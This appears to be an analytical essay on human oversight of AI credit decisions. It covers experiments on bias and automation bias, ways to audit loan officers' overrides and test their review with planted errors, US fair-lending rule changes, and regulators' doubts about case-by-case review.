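An officer can raise a lender's profits and still treat equally sound applicants differently because of their sex, race or nationality. The EU expects human review to reduce that risk, since Article 14 of the AI Act makes protecting fundamental rights a purpose of oversight. This works only if officers notice and reject biased recommendations and avoid adding their own bias to fair ones.

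### Professionals with a fair AI or a biased one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both requirements in an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from personnel departments. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment, which used real applicants but artificial loans and jobs.

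The applicants were 528 members of the public. They added up numbers for five minutes as a simulated job. Each also received a simulated loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units. They could then return any amount, and returned 108 units on average.

The team used these results to train two AI models for each task. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. For loans, leaving out gender and nationality reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high because the team did not set aside data for a final test.

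Each of the 1,411 professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times. 
The group without AI had 460 people, the fair AI group had 474 and the generic AI group had 477. The AI graded each of an applicant's characteristics and gave the applicant an overall grade. The instructions warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that it would not. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had returned, and personnel staff earned money for each correct sum.

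Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men and still favoured Germans. The warning did not protect applicants, since people followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one.

People did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a weak influence can still produce discrimination if it always favors the same group. If the AI prefers the man in 100 pairs of one man and one woman, and people follow it in 55, they choose ten more men than women.

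### Aversion, automation bias or guesswork?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, yet the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. This finding eases some researchers' worry that a prejudiced person could use a fair recommendation as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

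The label "aversion" doesn't fit perfectly, since choices did shift toward the generic AI's recommendations. Some of the apparent aversion may also have been guesswork. Bankers earned €4.40 on average, while the average applicant had returned about €4.64. If the pairs were typical of all applicants, the bankers could have done as well by choosing at random.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They doubted that an AI could rate an interview, complained that nobody had told them whether their decisions or the AI's were right, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A bank could, for example, allow an override only when the officer can name a relevant fact that the model lacks. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*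 (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

The task differed from bank lending because it measured a stranger's generosity rather than a borrower's ability to repay, and because the professionals had to choose one of two applicants, whereas a bank could refuse both. They also had little money at stake and no manager, lending policy or auditor. Participants thought the set-up was relevant to their jobs but questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much discrimination would occur at a bank. It is stronger evidence that professionals do not automatically correct a biased AI, because the participants had a clearer warning than most bank officers will get.

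Human review can reduce bias, as it reduced gender bias in Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment. The loan officers in that experiment had rich data to check the recommendation against, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants saw only six characteristics, all of which the generic AI had already used.

### Bias that one file cannot reveal

Even a careful loan officer cannot see some kinds of bias. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five language models to act as loan officers and set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They ran each application twice, changing only the applicant's race. The prompts included income, credit score, loan amount, debt relative to income and the loan's size relative to the property's value.

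All five models charged Black applicants more on average, by between 5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On the average loan of $285,000, 32 basis points come to about $900 in the first year. Four of the five gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study found in human lending after accounting for similar financial data.

When the prompt gave the applicant's university instead of race, the gaps shrank to between 1 and 16 basis points. The applicants had attended either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students identify as Black. The universities also differ in other ways, including religion, so this version is weaker evidence of racial bias.

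The direction of the bias also varied. When one model, Command R, received only the applicant's credit score and race, its interest rates were 97 basis points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. When it received the full financial details, its rates were 23 basis points higher for Black applicants. A lender therefore cannot correct the bias by telling officers to adjust every rate in one direction.

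These models date from July 2024, so the figures do not show how biased current ones are. Cook and Kazinnik also acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model set rates alone, and describe their set-up as a worst case. But even with a newer model, an officer who sees a recommended rate of 6.3% cannot tell whether the same applicant would have got 6.1% with a different name or university. To find out, the lender has to run altered copies of the file, as with the gender swaps in *MASCA*.

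A lender that finds a racial gap still has to fix the model. Cook and Kazinnik warn that instructing a model to avoid bias may only hide the bias. They instead adjusted a model's internal signals, which reduced the gap by a third on average and by 70% at best.

### Warning reviewers about bias

A lender could also show officers how biased the model is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this idea outside lending. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They simulated both the recommendations and the charts, and made exactly half of the recommendations correct.

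For each participant, the team measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points for people working alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. Gaps between men and women fell similarly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. People agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and they found the version with the chart harder to use.

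Chance could explain the fall in the gaps. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, so each racial group accounted for 4, 8 and 16 decisions. If someone treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time, luck alone produces an expected accuracy gap of about 27 percentage points with 4 decisions per group, 19 with 8 and 14 with 16. The measured gaps were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that the effect is large. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a bias warning would make a lender's officers fairer.

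### How overrides make a sound model unfair

Suppose a model treats two groups equally well, and officers may approve applicants it rejects or reject applicants it approves. Each group has 1,000 applicants with the same range of risks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | 700 | 700 |
| Officers refuse anyway | 14 (2%) | 42 (6%) |
| Model recommends refusal | 300 | 300 |
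| Officers approve anyway | 45 (15%) | 15 (5%) |
| All overrides | 59 | 57 |
| Final approvals | 731 | 673 |

The model would have approved 70% of applicants in each group. Officers override about 6% of its recommendations in each group, but most overrides in group A change a rejection to an approval, while most in group B do the reverse. As a result, group A's approval rate is almost six percentage points higher than group B's. A manager who looks only at the override rate will miss this gap.

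This can happen even if no officer dislikes group B. An officer may find it easier to believe an explanation from someone with a similar background, or may know which extra document would get a friend's application approved. The Chinese lender's officers made changes that were less profitable when the borrower came from their own province, which suggests that favouritism can cost the lender money as well as being unfair.

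An auditor should count upward and downward overrides separately for each group, do the same for changes to prices and loan amounts, and then compare applicants with similar scores. Suppose officers approve 20% of recommended refusals close to the cut-off and 5% of the rest, regardless of group. If each group has 300 recommended refusals, with 200 close to the cut-off in group A and 60 in group B, officers would approve 45 applicants from group A and 24 from group B. If they actually approved 45 and 15, the auditor has to explain the difference between 24 and 15, not the whole difference between 45 and 15.

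The remaining difference between the groups may have a good explanation, so the auditor should read the officers' reasons and check whether they accepted the same kind of evidence from both groups. Repayment data are of limited help. If officers demand more from group B, the few group B applicants they approve against the AI's recommendation should default less often, but 15 loans are far too few to test this. The 42 group B applicants whom officers turned down will never provide repayment data.

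Small numbers of cases also make it risky to judge individual officers. If reviewers overturn 45 of 300 refusals in one group and 15 of 300 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. An officer who overturns three of 20 refusals in one group and one of 20 in the other has the same percentages, but the difference could easily be chance.

To check for discrimination, the lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. US lenders generally record race for mortgages but are not allowed to ask for it on most other consumer loans, so auditors often estimate it from names and addresses, which adds error.

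An audit of overrides should also include the model's own recommendations, because if the model is biased against a group, more upward overrides for that group may be correcting the bias.

### Earnest's unrecorded overrides

Earnest, a US student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement over its underwriting. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, alleges that both Earnest's models and its people put applicants at risk of unfair treatment. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

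Earnest's models recommended whether to approve a loan and at what rate. On paper, an exception needed approval from a senior credit officer or a committee, but according to the Attorney General's Office, underwriters could override both recommendations at their discretion until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. An underwriter could give someone at a top law firm a better rate than the score supported. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

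Earnest had no written policy for making exceptions and no practice for recording them. The settlement does not establish that overrides favoured a particular race, and without records an auditor would have struggled to find out whether they did. The office alleges that Earnest also never tested its underwriters' discretionary decisions for discrimination, and that it later designed a model partly or wholly to replicate earlier lending decisions that the office calls arbitrary and unfair. If so, removing the underwriters' discretion would not have removed the effect of their past choices.

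The settlement requires Earnest to test its underwriting models every year. The company must also keep each application's data, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the final decision, the price and any later default. Those records would support the audit described above if they also included the officer's name, the reason for each override and an estimate of the applicant's group.

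### US rules on unequal effects

The Massachusetts case also concerned a practice that did not explicitly treat racial groups differently. Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the office says penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. US lawyers call this disparate impact. A lender can be liable for a policy that has a discriminatory effect and no legitimate business justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

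Federal credit rules no longer recognise disparate-impact liability, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed from Regulation B in a rule published in April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the regulator had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

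Two lawsuits challenge the Bureau's rule. Fair-housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias filed one in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). According to the same article, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the Bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the other suit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

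The Fair Housing Act separately covers home loans, and the Supreme Court has interpreted it as allowing disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the housing department proposed to repeal its own regulations on such claims and leave the standard to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). States can also bring cases under their own laws, as Massachusetts did in the Earnest case under its consumer protection act. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending.

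The federal change mainly affects claims about neutral rules and models, such as the college default rate. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the revised Regulation B. An officer who overrides the model to approve white applicants but refuses similar Black applicants because of their race still breaks federal law, whatever the model recommended.

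## Why review becomes a formality and how to test for it

An audit of overrides covers only the files on which the officer disagreed with the AI. On most files the officer agrees, and the records don't show whether the officer read for ten minutes or ten seconds before signing. Officers who start out checking carefully can gradually come to sign without checking, often for reasons that make sense from their position.

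### Why a better AI gets less scrutiny

Checking takes effort, and the effort is less likely to pay off when the AI is usually right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this into a model of recruitment. An AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a reviewer decides whether the candidate is good or bad. The AI's precision, a, determines how strongly good candidates' scores bunch towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0. At a = 1 the scores contain no information. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

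sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹).

The reviewer can act on this probability or check the case, which always reveals the truth. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision, checking is worthwhile only when the probability is between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the reviewer does better to act on the AI's figure without checking.

At a = 2 the formula reduces to s, and every score is equally likely, so the reviewer checks 80% of candidates. On the other 20% the AI is wrong one time in 20 on average, which makes 1% of all decisions wrong. The same calculation gives these results for more precise AIs:

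| AI alone is right | Reviewer checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% halves its own errors but increases errors in the final decisions by more than half. The reviewer is acting rationally by checking less, because the effort saved matters more to them than the extra errors. A bank that bears the losses may give the errors more weight.

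Dell'Acqua's model shows that better advice can lead to worse decisions, but it assumes that checks never fail. Under that assumption, Dell'Acqua also proves that people who underrate the AI decide more accurately. Real checks do fail. The US loan specialists described earlier, for example, became less accurate when they trusted their own reading over a better forecast.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and pick out people with enough mathematical ability for a software job. The CVs came from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. The others each had an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and their instructions gave its approximate accuracy. The first 12 CVs were practice.

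Recruiters followed the 85% accurate AI about 74% of the time and the 75% accurate AI about 53% of the time. Recruiters with no AI spent 20 seconds on each CV. Those with the more accurate AI took no longer, while those with the less accurate one took about ten seconds more. This is good evidence that people put in less effort when they know the advice is better.

There is much less evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions. Recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI and two or three percentage points more often with either imperfect AI, and the difference between the two AIs could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, and that result was borderline. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only about 74% of the time. Carelessly copying every answer would have scored 85%, so they must have rejected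 a lot of good advice. A lender should not buy a less accurate model on this evidence to keep its officers attentive.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a task, as when someone uses a calculator. Their three experiments covered 1,372 people and used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each time with a short explanation. Unlike the puzzle experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues, this design could show what people do with bad advice.

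In the first experiment, people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, since many of these people would have given the same tempting wrong answer without the chatbot. The drop from 46% to 32% is a fairer measure, although it includes people who never opened the chatbot. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. An officer's confidence in a decision may therefore only reflect how confidently the memo was worded.

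The experiments used puzzles and a chatbot running on a model that is now old, and nobody's job depended on the answers. Shaw told PsyPost that they were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, since it can be sensible to follow a system that is statistically better than you. If an officer signs everything a very accurate agent recommends, the decisions may be fine, but the lender is paying for a check it does not get.

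### Rare errors, long queues and exposed careers

The AI in both sets of experiments was wrong far more often than an approved credit agent should be, and it is harder to keep looking for errors when they are rare. At the lender with 20,000 memos a year, seven officers each review about 11 files a day. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, an officer sees a wrong one roughly every two days. If the rate falls to 1%, an officer who catches 60% of errors finds one about every three weeks.

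Review is also worth less when wrong recommendations are rarer. Suppose a wrong recommendation costs the lender €2,000 on average and reviewers catch 60% of them. A review then saves an average of €60 per file when 5% of recommendations are wrong, but €12 when 1% are wrong. If each review costs €40, the lender loses money by checking every file at the 1% error rate. The officer receives none of the savings, and so may stop looking for errors well before reviews become unprofitable for the lender.

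The longer the queue, the more files each check delays. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Those people followed wrong advice about as often as people without a limit, 72% against 75%, but were less able to find the right answer when they rejected it. Across the three experiments, the time limit cut the share of wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. A hurried officer may sense that an income figure is wrong but have no time to work out the right one. It would help to let officers put such a file on hold without explaining exactly what is wrong with it.

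Concern for their careers can also discourage officers from overruling the AI. Suppose the AI recommends refusal, but the officer has learned something that puts the applicant's chance of default at 5%. With the profit and loss from the earlier loan example, approval is worth €460 to the bank on average. For the officer, it means extra paperwork and a one-in-20 chance of having to explain why they overruled the system. If they sign the refusal, nobody will ask them to justify it. Overruling an approval is safer for the officer because a refused loan cannot default, but it may count against a sales target. The evidence that such fears affect decisions comes mostly from interviews. Staff in the German lending study mentioned fear of punishment, and some professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were unwilling to challenge company guidelines.

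Rewarding accuracy and giving immediate feedback can improve review. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without pay or feedback. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and even these people followed most of the wrong advice. Loan officers get much worse feedback, since a default may take a year to appear and they never find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

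Reviewers' skills may also fade. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can perform worse without it. Nobody seems to have measured this in loan officers. It would matter, because in Dell'Acqua's experiment the benefit of the weaker AI came almost entirely from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to think for themselves. An officer who has only read drafted memos may never have worked out a shopkeeper's income from a box of statements. A lender could track the problem by having officers decide a few closed files without AI every year.

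Review doesn't have to become a formality. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could examine or skip a list of candidates that an AI recommended. Recruiters who examined the list and then searched for more candidates themselves produced fairer results for men and women than either the AI or recruiters who skipped its list. The recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, so the jobs may have differed in other ways. Still, having to add their own work after seeing an AI's suggestions may keep reviewers more engaged than just signing off on them.

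### When a gate leads to more errors

Automatic checks can lose their benefit if they make reviewers less attentive. The agent in the earlier example makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Without a gate, an officer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 20. If a gate stops half of the errors and staff correct them, 25 remain. But the officer might relax, knowing that software has already checked each memo, and catch only 10% of those 25. That would leave 22.5 errors on average, slightly more than without the gate.

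This gate would reduce errors only if the officer's catch rate stayed above 20%. The danger is greatest when officers mistake a mediocre gate for a good one. Review also becomes much more expensive per error caught. At €40 a file, reviewing the remaining 975 files costs €39,000 and catches two or three errors. Without the gate, the lender spent €40,000 and caught 30.

The example assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the officer never overturns a sound recommendation. The fall from 60% to 10% is invented, and no study of loan officers has measured how much a gate changes their catch rate. The rate would probably fall somewhat even if officers tried just as hard, because a gate removes the errors that are easiest to find.

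### Two officers with the same override rate

Managers often use the override rate to check whether officers are really reviewing recommendations. The rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure whether the overrides were right. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 files containing 50 AI errors, and each overrides 50 recommendations. Both have an override rate of 5%, even if one corrected all 50 errors and the other corrected none.

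| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| AI errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Sound recommendations overturned | 10 | 45 |
| AI errors left in place | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 90 |

Both officers override 5% of the AI's recommendations, the same as its error rate. Across 1,000 files, officer A cuts the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 20, while officer B raises it to 90. A colleague who accepted every recommendation without reading the files would leave 50 wrong decisions, far fewer than officer B.

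A target for overrides would make things worse, because an officer who has to reach 5% can do so by overturning borderline cases at random. To tell the two officers apart, the lender needs some files for which it already knows the right answer.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put known errors in front of officers and count how many they find. Shaw and Nave did this with puzzles. A lender could do it as follows:

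1. People outside the lending team choose closed files and work out the right figures from the documents.
2. They put one realistic error into each AI memo, such as a yearly total presented as monthly pay or a missing car loan. The documents stay as they were.
3. They prepare a similar number of sound memos from other closed files.
4. The software mixes both kinds into the officers' normal queue, a few at a time.
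5. The testers record whether the officer found the planted error, objected to something else or signed.
6. The software stops every test file before it can trigger a payment or a letter, and the officer soon learns the result.

The test needs sound memos as well as flawed ones, because otherwise an officer who rejects everything would appear to catch every planted error. A rejection also counts as a catch only if the officer found the actual error, so refusing a loan because the applicant's trade seems risky doesn't count if the officer never noticed the missing debt.

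Suppose the officers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so they may be missing between about a quarter and more than half of such errors. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 52% and 67%. The lender should use these figures to judge the team before any individual, because an officer who caught four out of six errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 90%.

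The lender can also use the result to estimate how many real errors officers miss. If officers caught 30 real errors in the same period and their true catch rate is 60%, there were about 50 errors in total and they missed about 20. Across the confidence interval, the number missed could range from 11 to 37.

This calculation works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Errors that the gate has stopped are a convenient source, but officers normally see only the errors it missed. A better collection would include mistakes found later through complaints or audits. Planting errors may also make officers more alert, which would distort the measurement. If 1% of a quarter's 5,000 memos were already wrong, planting 40 more errors would almost double the number officers meet. However, planting errors may also be the least expensive way to keep officers alert.

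### Blind reviews and the records of real files

Planted errors work well for testing whether officers catch factual mistakes, but less well for testing their judgement, such as whether a bakery's falling sales should worry the lender. To test judgement, the lender can give a sample of files to a second officer who sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the first officer's decision. The sample should include files on which the first officer agreed with the AI, since an officer who accepts recommendations without reviewing them would also agree.

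Suppose the second officer disagrees on 24 of 200 such files, or 12%. Careful people often differ, so the lender needs a baseline from pairs of officers who decide the same files without AI. If those pairs disagree on 10% of files, 12% is not unusual. A third person should then examine the 24 files without knowing who made which decision. If that person sides with the second officer on 18, the first officer probably signed at least 18 wrong recommendations, or 9% of the sample. Some of the 24 files may have no right answer, and there could be more wrong recommendations among the 176 files on which everyone agreed.

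Two hundred blind reviews cost €8,000 at €40 each, so lenders will be tempted to use the records they already have instead. The most useful of these is the time an officer spends on each file. Nobody can read a 40-page file in 20 seconds, so a very short time is good evidence that the officer did not review it. A long time is weak evidence of a review, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else.

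The number of documents an officer opens is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems, because people can keep opening the same pages while paying less attention to them. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters clicked about eight times per CV to reveal its sections. This barely differed between the groups, even though recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each CV than those working alone. A lender that tracked only clicks would have missed this difference in time.

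Written reasons can show whether an officer used the file. "Income verified, policy met" would fit almost any approval, whereas "the May deposit is a tax refund, so I left it out of income" could only come from someone who had read the statements. An auditor could test this by giving a colleague the reasons for one decision, along with its file and four similar ones, and asking which file the reasons match. If they fit all five, they are very weak evidence that the officer used the file. The length of the reasons is a poor guide. Officers at the Chinese lender may have written more when they wanted to justify a larger loan, and an officer can now ask a chatbot for a convincing paragraph.

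The lender ultimately cares about repayment, but repayment data arrive late, cover only the loans it made, and usually come in small samples. If officers approve 50 applicants whom the AI would have refused, and five default, the default rate is 10%, just under the 11.8% break-even rate in the earlier example. But the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so these overrides could be very profitable or steadily lose money. Repayment data are more useful for checking a large group of officers over several years than for deciding whether last quarter's reviews were genuine.

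### Gaming the tests and protecting people

Officers will try to spot the test files, and will succeed if every one has an old date or an applicant nobody has phoned about. They may also warn each other. Managers will be tempted to plant errors so obvious that the team scores 95%. The people who design the tests should therefore not report to the head of lending, and they should keep changing the type and difficulty of the errors. If bonuses depend on the catch rate, the lender must also count false alarms on sound files, or officers will start sending everything back.

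Planting errors deceives employees, though only mildly if they know about the programme but not which files are tests. The lender should announce the programme in advance and explain how it will and will not use the results. Punishing an officer over six test files would be unfair because six is too few to judge anyone by, and it would teach colleagues to hide their doubts. It is better to use the results for prompt feedback, since feedback combined with pay helped a lot in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

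The duty to applicants is stricter. Nobody should put an error into the file of someone awaiting a decision, even with a plan to correct it later, because the plan can fail. A closed file is safer, but it still contains a real person's finances, so the lender should change the identifying details and confirm that data protection law allows this use. An invented applicant avoids the privacy problem but tends to look too neat. In either case, the software must prevent the test from triggering a credit bureau search, and the lender must keep the results out of its lending statistics and model training data.

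Tests also take officers' time away from real applicants. Reviewing 40 test files with errors and 40 without, at half an hour each, takes 40 hours per quarter, or about one day's work for the team of seven.

### The case against reviewing every output

Some regulators doubt that case-by-case review is the right control. A Risk.net article from May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want institutions to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as institutions did before generative AI. An earlier version of the article attributed these views to the Bank of England and Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, so it is safer to read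 them as the opinions of individual officials than as the FSB's position.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar argument about AI agents in a speech in June. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that a human in the loop for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic". The banks and insurers at three roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) also saw agents as a challenge to keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Firms would save money by doing fewer reviews, but they may still be right.

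The FSB, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes a less drastic line in its own text. The consultation version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, lists 12 practices. They include both clear responsibilities and accountability throughout the organisation and "appropriate and effective human oversight" that reflects how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. The FSB offers the practices as a menu, not as an international standard. The final report came out in October, also with 12 practices, according to Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

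The consultation report also warned that agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight" because they could stray from a firm's intentions before staff can notice or intervene, GMA Network reported. This concern applies more to an agent that moves money in milliseconds than to one that drafts a mortgage memo. The lender in the example handles 80 memos a day, and a person can read a memo before the lender acts on it.

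The strongest argument for making someone responsible for the whole process is that they can find patterns of error that no single reviewer can see. If the agent misreads one payslip format, seven officers may each correct it occasionally without realising that it affects hundreds of files. Someone who answers for the whole process has a reason to collect those corrections and fix the cause. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* argues that human accountability works when people design the rules and handle the cases that the system refers to them. Its founder discloses a commercial interest in the system design it recommends, including a prototype and a pending patent application. But the response also says that human review should be "designed and tested as a control, not assumed to be one", which holds whichever side is right.

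The objection is that a process can perform well on average and still fail a particular applicant. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 10,000 files wrong, a 1% error rate that most executives would consider good. If 40 of those errors fall on the 200 seasonal workers among the applicants, one in five of them gets a wrong recommendation. Better monitoring could reveal this if the lender records which applicants are seasonal workers. It would not help the man with the severance pay, whose situation fitted no field. Learning that a senior manager is accountable for the system also does little for a refused applicant. A good average is no answer to an applicant who uses the right to human intervention after an automated refusal.

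Case-by-case review protects such applicants only if the officer reads the file, and the experiments give little reason to assume this happens. The two approaches therefore depend on each other more than the debate suggests. Whoever is responsible for the process should also be responsible for the officers' catch rate and report it alongside the model's accuracy. If tests show that officers catch almost nothing on routine files, the lender could stop reviewing most of them and use the time for applicants who say the system made a mistake.
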